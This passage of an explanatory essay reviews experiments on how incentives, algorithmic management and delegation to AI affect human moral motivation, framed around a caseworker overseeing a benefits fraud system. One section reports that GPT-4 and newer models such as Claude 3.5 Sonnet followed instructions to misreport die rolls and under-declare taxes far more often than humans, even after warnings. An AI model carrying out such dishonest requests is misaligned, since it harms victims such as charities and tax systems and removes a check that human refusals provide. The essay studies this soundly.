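Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe several experiments in which moral motives did not recover when an incentive ended, at least not straight away, so an organisation may not be able to undo its mistake by withdrawing the incentive. In one, 98 Australian students chose how much to contribute to a common pool, then had to contribute a minimum for four rounds, then chose freely again. They ended up contributing 20% less than at the start. In Switzerland, a scheme matched students' donations to two funds for needy fellow students. Donations rose during the matching, but students who had experienced it were much less likely to give afterwards, so the scheme had no significant effect overall.

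Penalties can also leave people more cooperative. In one of the games where players could punish low contributors, players who had been fined contributed more after the punishments ended than those who had only received disapproval.

*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight gift-exchange experiments, in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to give in return. Workers usually respond to a better wage with more effort, even when nothing obliges them to. Following a period with incentive contracts, voluntary cooperation could remain lower after the contracts were gone, even when the same employer and worker dealt with each other repeatedly.

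This was mainly because employers paid less. The relationship between wages and effort hardly changed. Suppose a worker gives one unit of effort for every 10 units of wage. If the employer used to pay 50 and now pays 30, effort drops from 5 to 3, although the worker is as willing as ever to return a favour. So a lasting fall in effort doesn't prove that workers' motives have changed. In this example, abolishing the incentive would do little to restore effort until the employer also went back to paying 50.

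Conservation schemes raise the same worry, because land users who get used to payment might do less for nature once it stops than they did before it began. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* pools experiments in which 2,894 people who live from natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and people did not conserve less after the payments ended than before they began. The evidence is extensive and comes from the right kind of participants, but they were playing games, and the meta-analysis raises doubts about how well the experiments were designed and how far they apply to real schemes. The near-zero average change after payments ended could also hide some groups who conserved less and others who conserved more.

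The field studies that IZA World of Labor reviews also suggest that rewards don't cause lasting crowding out. Blood donors gave no less after a reward ended than before it was introduced. In rural India, a scheme that combined monitoring with bonuses reduced teachers' absences, which stayed lower after it ended.

Lasting harm therefore seems to be the exception over the periods researchers have studied, but slower changes are harder to rule out. In one study, bicycle messengers in Switzerland and the United States played a game with no obvious connection to their work. Those whose firms paid by performance were 12 to 15% more likely to betray a partner who had cooperated with them. The researchers compared only messengers who were unlikely to have chosen their firm for its pay scheme, so the difference may have come from the job itself. This is only one study, but its participants had worked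 under incentives in real jobs rather than for an hour in a laboratory.

### Actions with mixed motives

Blood donation and charity are unusual because they mostly benefit other people. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup's *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (2025) argues that incentives are unlikely to crowd out *mixed-motive* behaviour, which people do partly for themselves and partly for others. Its main example is vaccination, which protects both the person vaccinated and anyone they might infect.

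On this argument, people value being able to show that they care about others. An unpaid gift to charity shows this clearly, because there is little other reason to make it. Paying donors makes their motive less clear, so they lose something they valued and may stop giving. Getting vaccinated doesn't clearly show kindness even when it is unpaid, because people may only want to avoid getting ill. Payment adds a second selfish explanation, so there is little left to lose. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore predicted that paying people would not crowd out mixed-motive behaviour, and their experimental evidence supported this.

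A study of American volunteer firefighters fits their starting assumption, but not the idea that only mixed motives matter. Small stipends increased turnout at fires among volunteers who didn't care much about their image. They had no effect on those who did, as if the money had taken away about as much motivation as it added.

Field evidence on vaccination is also favourable. In *Incentives to Vaccinate*, an experiment with 5,324 people, a guaranteed $20 raised the vaccination rate by 13 percentage points at first and by 9 points over a longer period. The payment had no harmful effect on later vaccinations.

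However, *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports crowding out in an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven were willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined it when the researchers asked them to consider a payment. Thinking about the payment also lowered their belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points and their sense that getting vaccinated was a way to help others by 10.

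The two results are compatible, because the first experiment measured actual vaccinations in a broad group, while the second measured willingness among people who already had doubts. The fall in perceived safety also suggests that something other than signalling played a part, since a person who is offered money for a vaccine may wonder what is wrong with it. Kornhauser and colleagues' argument explains why a payment needn't spoil the moral signal, but a payment could still put people off by making them suspicious of the vaccine.

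### Where crowding out is most likely

Crowding out is most likely when people already have strong moral motives and their action clearly shows those motives to others. Small payments are especially risky. In one experiment, people said they were much less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a little money than for none, but a moderate payment made them more willing. A larger payment doesn't always make up for the lost motivation. When 180 Israeli students went door to door collecting donations, those paid a high reward collected more than those paid a low one, but unpaid students collected the most.

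The effect of an incentive also depends on who imposes it and on whom. People react badly to a control that expresses distrust or helps someone else take an unfair share. In a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game that included informal agreements, the hidden cost of control appeared again when the minimum bound only the agent, but not when it bound both sides. Rewards for blood donors seem to work best when they are familiar and look like thanks rather than payment.

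An incentive is least likely to do harm when people have few moral motives for the task to begin with, or when everyone already assumes they have selfish reasons too. It may even strengthen moral motives if it makes a duty clearer. Vertova and Galbiati told Italian students that they had an obligation to contribute a certain amount to a common pool, though nobody had to obey. The stated obligation raised contributions more when combined with a weak financial incentive than on its own. Without it, even a strong incentive had no effect. Incentives can also reassure people that others won't take advantage of them. Students at Hokkaido University cooperated more when they knew other players would face a penalty for not cooperating, although they faced none themselves.

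In a bribery experiment by Serra, British students played public officials who could demand bribes from citizens. The threat of an audit from above didn't reduce the number who demanded a bribe, and those who did asked for larger bribes. When citizens could also report corrupt officials, fewer officials demanded bribes.

Paying the caseworker a bonus for finishing routine files on time would therefore probably do little harm, because everyone knows she does that work partly for her salary. A small bonus for each claimant she calls after hours would be riskier. Nobody has ever paid her for those calls, so they are among the few things she does at work that clearly show she cares.

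## Does crowding out carry over from incentives to AI?

The experiments on crowding out changed what people gained or lost by an act, or required a minimum amount of it, but still let them decide what to do. Parents in Haifa chose when to pick up their children, and the students in Falk and Kosfeld's game chose how much to produce. An AI system that flags claims and suspends payments takes over the decision. The caseworker earns nothing extra by agreeing with it and pays no fine for disagreeing, so it isn't obvious that the findings apply to her.

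### Checking less without caring less

If the caseworker makes less effort once the system arrives, the reason may have nothing to do with her motives. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept an AI's answer for free or work out her own answer at some cost. She does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − e / (r + p)

- P_AI is the probability that the AI is right.
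- P_H is the probability that she would be right if she worked it out herself.
- e is the cost of her effort.
- r is what she gains from a correct decision, and p is what she loses from a wrong one.

Suppose the caseworker would decide 90% of files correctly if she read them properly, and the system gets 85% right. If e = 1, r = 6 and p = 4, the last term is 0.1, so she accepts the output of any system that is right more than 80% of the time. That includes this one, even though she would make fewer mistakes by reading the files properly.

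Holstein and colleagues treat r and p as ordinary rewards and penalties, but these could also include how much the caseworker minds wronging a claimant. If she stopped minding, and r + p fell from 10 to 4, she would accept any system that was right more than 65% of the time. Crowding out has occurred only if she cares less, but from the outside she would look the same if she had found an easier way to get through her files.

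Incentives can also affect the person who checks the AI. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus on any image they got right without the AI's answer, and tended to chase the bonus at the expense of accuracy. A third group also earned 3p, but their bonus was 6p and applied only to images where the AI was unsure. They relied less on wrong advice and performed better. Mislabelling a picture harmed nobody, so the experiment can't show whether such a bonus would weaken a caseworker's concern for claimants.

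### What the four mechanisms predict

Incentives can carry *bad news* about whoever imposes them. The caseworker might conclude from the new system that her agency doubts her judgement, or that it mainly wants to stop payments. She would then have less reason to make an extra effort for the agency. But in most of the experiments, the person who imposed the control also benefited from the effort. The caseworker's effort benefits claimants, who had no say in the system, so it is less clear that she would reduce her effort for them.

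She can't learn from the flags what anyone thinks of her, unless she attributes intentions to software. People may be less suspicious of a machine's motives than of a person's. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), consumers responded more favourably to an AI than to a human in a role that included enforcing moral standards. The bad-news explanation therefore gives the weakest prediction of the four.

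*Moral disengagement* gives a stronger reason to expect crowding out to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on anyone sending a message. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a game that Houser and colleagues ran with 532 American students, much like the one in which investors could threaten trustees with a fine. In some rounds, the experimenters imposed the threat instead of the investor. When the investor asked for a lot compared with the size of the fine, the threat reduced what trustees returned, whether the investor or the experimenters had imposed it.

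Even wording can have this effect. Hoffman and colleagues gave students a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers made lower offers when the experimenters called the game an "exchange" between a seller and a buyer. A screen that shows the caseworker a fraud score of 0.83 might lead her to think of the file as a forecasting problem rather than a decision about a family's rent. But later work suggests that labels sometimes change what people expect from others rather than what they care about.

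AI could also bring moral reasons to mind. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations with moral reasoning influenced people's moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other humans did. Recommendations without reasons had less influence. So a system that explained why a suspension might be unfair could have a different effect from one that only showed a score. However, the study measured what people judged to be right, not what they would give up to do it.

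*Control aversion* predicts different reactions depending on how much choice the caseworker keeps. She may resent a system that suspends payments by default and sends her forty files a day, but she might feel freer than before if she could choose which files to hand over. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* offers some evidence from creative work that people dislike a passive role. It reports that when people had only a passive role in the early stages of a creative task, both their satisfaction and the quality of the work could suffer. The better writers may have had more to lose from being left out.

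The *learning* mechanism concerns what people infer about each other. AI could make generosity look rarer than it is, as payments do in Hwang and Bowles's model. When a claimant's payments resume, a new recruit can't tell whether a colleague fought for the claimant or the software corrected itself. If recruits conclude that hardly anyone goes out of their way for claimants, they may not do so either. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a related process, in which moral AI agents change which human preferences spread. A one-hour experiment is too short to observe such a process.

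### An algorithm that sets the minimum

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, came closest to repeating Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with a machine. They had 244 people, nearly all students, work for another participant, the principal. In each of five rounds, the workers had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their midpoints. The worker and the principal each earned 12 points, or 6 cents, for every correctly placed slider.

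Before each round, the worker learned whether there would be a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the group. A worker who missed it earned nothing for that round, but the principal still got paid for every correct slider. The principal decided whether to impose the minimum on some workers, while an algorithm decided on the principal's behalf for the others, who didn't know that it was choosing at random.

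Dorner and Fellner-Röhling expected a minimum to reduce performance, as Falk and Kosfeld had found. Instead, when a human imposed one, workers placed more sliders than those whose principal set no minimum, while performance hardly changed when the algorithm imposed it. The height of the minimum made no clear difference in either case.

Workers who faced a minimum did equally well under a human boss and an algorithm, but those without one did slightly better under the algorithm. This is odd if not setting a minimum is a sign of trust, since only the human could have meant it as one. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Burdin and colleagues, workers tried harder when their principal gave up control than when a neutral third party did so.

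The evidence that human and machine control have different effects is also weak. If their effects were the same, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.058). The result for workers without a minimum is about as uncertain (p = 0.055). Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had planned to analyse only the first round, where they found no effects. The differences appeared when they pooled all five rounds. In later rounds, principals may have chosen whom to control partly based on what happened earlier, whereas the algorithm's choices stayed random.

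The task also limited how much crowding out could occur. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, everything an agent produced beyond the minimum was a gift to the principal. Here the workers earned money for each slider too, so even a resentful worker had a reason to keep going.

Their feelings about control were closer to what crowding research predicts. On a five-point scale, workers with a human principal rated their motivation at 3.39 with a minimum and 4.01 without one. Under the algorithm, the ratings were almost identical, at 3.81 and 3.83. Workers also saw a human's decision to impose the minimum as less benevolent than an algorithm's. People seemed to take control by a machine less personally, but workers with a human principal still performed better with the minimum than without it, even though they reported lower motivation.

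After the slider task, each worker received 100 points and could send any part of them to the same principal, as investors did in Fehr and Rockenbach's game, but with no threat of a fine. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, and Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no clear difference between those controlled by a human and those controlled by the algorithm. Among all workers, control had no significant effect on the amount sent. So a machine's decision may reduce workers' trust in the principal, even when the principal had no influence over it. Staff who dislike a system that head office bought could likewise come to trust their agency less.

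Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, tested more directly whether people react to the decision to automate. She gave 254 online workers 120 points each and let them choose how many to spend on effort. Each point spent earned a manager two points. Workers whose effort reached a threshold got a 120-point bonus, paid by the experimenter. In the ordinary process, the manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's effort. In the automated process, the manager had to set it beforehand, and the computer applied it.

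Workers offered about 11 points less effort under the automated process. If the bad-news mechanism were responsible, they should have reacted more strongly when the manager had chosen automation than when it was assigned at random. The difference was in that direction but wasn't statistically significant. Workers also didn't rate the automated process as clearly less fair. They expected its threshold to be about 11 points lower, which matches the fall in effort, although managers set similar thresholds for both processes.

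The workers may simply have thought that less effort would be enough. This resembles the second explanation of the Haifa fines, in which parents learned that lateness had milder consequences than they had feared. A caseworker might check less because she thinks the system means her agency now expects less checking. If so, the agency could correct her by telling her what it expects, but that wouldn't help much if she had stopped caring.

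### Lower pay from a machine

Minimums are a mild form of control. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a form that people could resent more, in which their pay depended on a manager's rating. In the experiment, 382 players of the video game Minecraft had three rounds of up to ten minutes each to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

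Each player's manager was a human, a human who received an AI's recommendations, that AI alone, or a different AI. The first AI rated players by rules that humans had defined, and the second had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness compared with human manager | Motivation compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – | – |
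| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers without any clear loss of motivation. Players had also rated their own skill before they started. Those who got a worse rating from a human manager than they had given themselves tended to think it unfair, but the rating affected their sense of fairness much less when the rule-based AI gave it.

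Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less intention in an algorithm's decision, so a low rating from one feels less like disrespect. Players again minded being rated below their own estimate when a human manager delivered the ratings with AI advice, which supports this reading. But the researchers didn't ask players how much intention they saw in the ratings, so this remains an interpretation.

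The 40% figure also sounds more dramatic than what the players experienced. They didn't lose a wage they had been earning, and players under the AI didn't know what human managers paid. Human managers were generous, rating 46% of performances as advanced when only 31% of players had described themselves that way. The rule-based AI rated 88% as intermediate, which is how 61% of players had described themselves. Much of the pay gap therefore came from the human managers' generosity. The other AI rated 47% of performances as beginner level, which meant no pay, and its workers did lose motivation. Either the harsher treatment or the way it judged them could explain that.

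If people take a machine's acts less personally, AI should cause less crowding out through bad news than a human manager would. But Dong and colleagues warn that the muted reaction also removes a check on exploitation, because anger at unfair treatment helps to restrain managers. They studied people's reactions to their own pay, but oversight might weaken in a similar way when the victim is somebody else. A caseworker who would be outraged if a colleague cut off an honest family's benefits might feel only resignation when the software does it.

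Machines may also inspire less goodwill. Strobel reviews an experiment by Corgnet in which workers reacted less badly when an algorithm rather than a human dismissed them. Those who kept their jobs generally worked better if a human had chosen them, though for most tasks the difference wasn't significant.

A larger experiment measured something closer to a moral motive. *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article from the Technical University of Munich, describes how Granulo and colleagues paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of the workers, and a person guided and evaluated the rest. The two groups' slogans were about equally good. But when later asked to advise others on writing slogans, the workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality.

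This result doesn't fit easily with the Minecraft study. The workers kept up their own performance but did less for other people, so measuring output alone would have missed the change. In a separate study with imagined workplaces, Granulo and colleagues found that willingness to help dropped only when the algorithm evaluated performance, and not when it planned schedules. The drop persisted when a human manager used the algorithm, so putting a person in charge may not be enough to prevent it. But advising a stranger about slogans is a small favour, and the workers asked to do it were being judged by an algorithm, not overseeing one as the caseworker is supposed to.

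### Going back to unaided work

AI might also make a task less attractive without judging or controlling anyone. In four experiments, Wu and colleagues (2025, summarised in Fortune, 2025) had about 3,500 people do ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone, while others didn't switch. Those who switched reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom.

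The pattern resembles Deci's puzzle experiment, but ChatGPT doesn't pay anyone, so his explanation about money doesn't fit well. People may have felt less ownership of the work, or unaided writing may have seemed slow after seeing how quickly a machine could do it. That sense of slowness could wear off within days.

AI doesn't always reduce motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students who learned with AI became more motivated than those taught conventionally. Both sets of results can be right, since people may enjoy a task more with AI and then enjoy it less when they have to work without it.

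None of this is much evidence about moral motives. Wu and colleagues measured interest and boredom, not what people would sacrifice to make a performance review fair, even though a review can affect someone's career. After a year with the fraud system, the caseworker might find ringing claimants tedious but still do it because a family's rent is at stake. Boredom would matter more for the routine checks, where she has no particular family in mind.

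### How to test it directly

Researchers have tested parts of two mechanisms with machines. The studies of algorithmic control and pay suggest that machines provoke less control aversion and convey less bad news than people do, though the trust results and the slogan experiment show that machines can still have harmful social effects. There is much less evidence on moral disengagement. Houser's game suggests that it could happen without human intention, but the game didn't involve AI. There are models of learning but no comparable experiment with AI. In all the experiments on AI management, the participants were the people being managed, not overseers who could protect someone else from the machine.

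A direct test would need overseers, real claimants and a sacrifice. Researchers could hire people to decide small claims on a real hardship fund. Everyone would decide alone at first. The researchers would then randomly assign some to continue alone, some to oversee an AI that made the decisions, and some to oversee a person who made them as well as the AI did.

Occasionally, the researchers would tell each participant about a claim that another office had wrongly refused, and offer to correct the error if the participant gave up some of their pay. Participants wouldn't have to find the error, so their vigilance and skill wouldn't affect the result, and correcting it would take the same effort in every group. Because another office made the mistake, participants couldn't excuse themselves by blaming their own AI or colleague.

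Suppose people who decide alone give up an average of £3 out of £10. If those who oversee an AI give up £2, while those who oversee a person still give up £3, something about the AI has weakened the moral motivation of the people overseeing it. If both groups of overseers give up £2, the cause is more likely to be handing over decisions in general. The researchers could then remove the AI and make the offer again to see whether the amount returns to £3.

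Researchers could separate the mechanisms by changing one feature at a time. To test for bad news, they could tell some overseers that a manager chose the AI because he doubted their judgement, and others that it was assigned by lottery. To test for moral disengagement, they could show some overseers only a score and others the claimant's own account. To test for control aversion, they could let some overseers choose which claims to hand to the AI. Learning would take much longer to study, because new recruits would have to work alongside the overseers for months before researchers could tell whether the recruits had picked up a lower standard.

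## Do people act less morally when AI can decide for them?

In the experiments on AI management, a machine controlled or judged people's work. In another group of experiments, people faced a moral choice of their own and could pass it to someone or something else. Researchers studied delegation to other people for years before they tried it with AI.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person hiring and the agent both feel less responsible, because the first doesn't make the stingy choice and the second is only carrying out orders.

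Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame moves to the delegate. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally, or take 9 points, give 9 to player B and leave 1 for each of the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who gained as much as A from the unfair split. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

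When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. The students playing A seem to have expected this, because 17% of them delegated when punishment was impossible and 56% did when it was possible. When punishment was possible, delegating also earned A the most, because enough Bs chose the unfair split.

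In another version, A could hand the choice to a die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. Using a die therefore reduced the blame on A, though by less than delegating to a person did. The effect of delegating to an AI system might fall anywhere between these two, depending on whether people see it as a tool or as something that makes decisions.

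Those students were mostly protecting their earnings. When nobody could punish them, two-thirds took the unfair split themselves. But people also delegate to avoid thinking badly of themselves, which requires a situation where their actions are hard to connect with a selfish intention. Economists call such a situation *moral wiggle room*, a term from experiments by Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007. A manager who orders staff to cut off honest claimants knows what he has asked for, but if he sets a fraud system to reduce overpayments by a tenth, he can tell himself that he never asked for honest people to lose their rent money. He is *shifting responsibility*, which means involving another agent in a decision to feel less responsible for it or to make others hold him less responsible.

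### Setting a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines give people room to cheat. Their 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six would get 60. The stakes were tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling.

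The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, using one of three kinds of instruction.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
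| A machine given a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who used the dial didn't have to tell the machine to lie. *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with two of the researchers, compares using the dial to telling an accountant to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, instead of explaining how to lie on the form.

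The dial might exaggerate how many people meant to cheat, because someone who moved it one position away from full accuracy may not have thought of that as lying. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also reports that between a third and a half of the people who set a goal cheated as much as they could, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

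People may also take a dial with profit at one end to mean that profit is an acceptable goal. The researchers got similar results after changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels also imply that profit is acceptable. So the dial may have changed what people thought the task allowed, as well as giving them an excuse. That would be a form of moral disengagement, like the lower offers students made when experimenters called a game an "exchange". The result would be just as relevant to a benefits office, where a target for cutting overpayments also shows managers what the agency wants.

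When participants wrote explicit rules, a fifth fewer of them were honest than when people reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this drop, and wiggle room doesn't explain it, because participants had to spell out the lie. One possible reason is that a rule covers all ten rolls, so participants had to decide to lie only once instead of every time a low number came up.

In this study, everyone in the machine groups had to delegate, so dishonest people choosing the machine can't explain the results. In another version, 801 new participants could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated whichever interface they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer ones to attract more people. Those who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who had been required to. Most people who used the dial cheated, but they don't seem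 to have chosen it in order to cheat.

### Asking for dishonesty in plain words

None of these results shows that people request more dishonesty from machines than from other people, because no human assistant took part. Telling a person to "maximize profit" might have given participants just as good an excuse. Language models allow a fairer comparison because they can follow the same written instructions as a human.

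Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is close to the rate among people who wrote rules and far below the rate among people who used the dial. The instructions for humans and those for machines did not clearly differ (p = 0.12).

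The researchers then tried a task in which cheating had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they wanted machine agents to cheat slightly more, declaring 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Independent readers couldn't detect this difference in the instructions. The gap could matter across a whole tax system, but it's tiny next to the effect of the dial, so the vagueness of the instructions seems to matter far more than whether a machine or a person receives them.

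People may also get dishonest help by choosing an agent that has been dishonest before. In a supplementary study, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

The difference was much larger in what the agents did. The researchers recruited 975 people as human agents in the die-roll task and paid them more if they followed their instructions. Both the humans and OpenAI's model GPT-4 almost always followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The gap in the die-roll task remained when the researchers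 gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, so it didn't come from how people had phrased their requests.

Suppose a hundred managers each ask an agent to do something thoroughly dishonest. About 42 would get it from human agents, and about 93 would get it from GPT-4. Dishonesty would more than double even though the managers were no worse than before. In the caseworker's old office, a supervisor who wanted to stop payments to honest families needed someone willing to do it, and many people would have refused. An agency that replaces caseworkers with software loses those refusals, regardless of whether anyone's motives change.

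Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings could make the models refuse to cheat. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting them. They put each message either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best but usually left some cheating. A company would have to write such a ban for every task and foresee each way of cheating.

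GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings, but the warnings had less effect on the newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer models more strongly to please users. All four models are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The effect of the dial depends on people, so there is less reason to think it has changed.

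### Handing over a choice between two charities

People may also want to get rid of a moral decision when neither option benefits them. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this with 5,639 people in Germany and the United States. In the main version, a participant who did nothing for 20 seconds would send $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to buy a mosquito net for one child. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to provide vitamin A for seven children. Either donation could save a life. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect anyone's earnings.

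Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision, some to another participant and others to an AI. They knew that if they did, they would never learn the outcome. The researchers ran the experiment first with students, then with larger samples that matched the population in age and gender. In the larger samples, they told some participants that the choice was hypothetical.

| Participants | Delegated when the delegate was an AI | Delegated when the delegate was a human |
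|---|---|---|
| Students, real donation | 17% | 7% |
| Larger samples, real donation | 30% | 16% |
| Larger samples, hypothetical donation | 26% | 21% |

Most people made the choice themselves, but they were more willing to leave it to an AI than to another person. This is surprising, because people usually say in surveys that they dislike machines making moral decisions. Those surveys tend to ask people to respond as observers or as the person the decision affects. Hüholt and Szech argue that people feel differently when they have to make the difficult decision themselves.

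Real donations made people more likely to delegate to an AI and less likely to delegate to a human. Laziness can't easily explain both changes. Participants in the hypothetical version never had to pick a charity, so delegating saved more effort when the donation was real, which should have increased delegation to humans as well. Perhaps, as Hüholt and Szech suggest, people feel that if a human is going to decide, it should be them. They may see an AI as a different way of making the decision.

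Participants who delegated also reported less responsibility. On a five-point scale that combined how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how much moral duty they felt, they scored 0.76 points lower than those who decided for themselves. The gap was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. It isn't clear whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who already felt less responsible were more likely to delegate.

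The evidence on beliefs is better, because the researchers compared whole, randomly assigned groups. All participants rated how good AI is at moral decisions, including those who could only delegate to a human. In the human groups, the average rating was 2.47 out of 5 whether or not the donation was real. In the AI groups, it was 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. The groups should have started with the same opinions of AI, so it looks as if people thought better of it when they had a real decision to hand off to it.

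This shift is small, and the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so most people didn't convince themselves that AI is a good moral judge. When participants had a real decision to delegate, they rated AI as more able to feel emotions such as compassion and guilt, but not as more able to plan or foresee consequences. They had learned nothing about the AI that could justify this, so wishful thinking seems a better explanation than that the real decision made them think harder about what AI can do.

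The students' stated reasons are consistent with this. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a human. Only 19% of the first group said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of the second. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it would probably have decided much as another participant would. Nobody told the students this, but they had been given no reason to expect better decisions from the AI.

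Delegating this decision wasn't clearly wrong. Both charities were excellent, and people who found the choice very difficult delegated much more often than those who found it very easy (41% versus 17% in the larger samples). Danaher's argument for letting machines take on tragic choices might even support delegating here. The self-serving belief is more worrying than the delegation. An overseer has to judge whether an AI system is good enough to rely on, and these results suggest that she may overrate it when relying on it would spare her a hard decision.

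### Keeping the money

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), people did have something to gain. Each participant divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT, though this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35% of participants involved it despite the delay, and they gave significantly less.

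To test whether any extra step between giver and recipient would have had this effect, Tontrup and Sprigman had other participants follow the same procedure with a simple computer program that didn't act like an agent. This let them separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effects of distance and of anything ChatGPT contributed to the decision. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

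Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, and prosocial people, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve it. Lower giving among its users is therefore probably not explained by selfish people choosing it more often. Suppose prosocial people usually give $4 and selfish people $1. If the group using ChatGPT is mostly prosocial and still gives less than the other group, its members are probably giving less than they otherwise would. Selfish people have less use for an excuse, because keeping the money doesn't trouble them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model of incentives has a similar implication, that people with the strongest moral motives have the most moral motivation to lose.

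Other experiments have had mixed results. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes early results from experiments by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, who plan to include 3,200 people. In a game about dividing money, participants made more generous choices when they delegated to an AI than when they decided for themselves, but delegation reduced cooperation in three other games.

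Terrucha and Köbis let people control how the AI would act, for example by writing its rules or setting its goals. Working out in advance how an agent should share money might remind people what they think is fair, but this can't be the whole explanation, because people who configured an agent in similar ways in the die-roll task became less honest. In the other three games, what a player earns also depends on what the other player does, so people may have cooperated less because they expected less cooperation from the other player, rather than because they cared less about cooperating.

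In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had participants decide how to divide money together with either another human or a machine. Those paired with a machine felt no less responsible or guilty than those paired with a human, and their choices were hardly more selfish. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and a program that can't hold a conversation may seem less able to share responsibility. It also compared a machine partner with a human one. People who share a decision with another human may already feel less responsible than people who decide alone, and sharing it with a machine could have the same effect.

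### Letting a machine's bad decision stand

The caseworker did not choose to delegate, since her agency installed the system and left her to stop its mistakes. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments closer to her situation, in which either a machine could correct a human's decisions or a human could correct a machine's.

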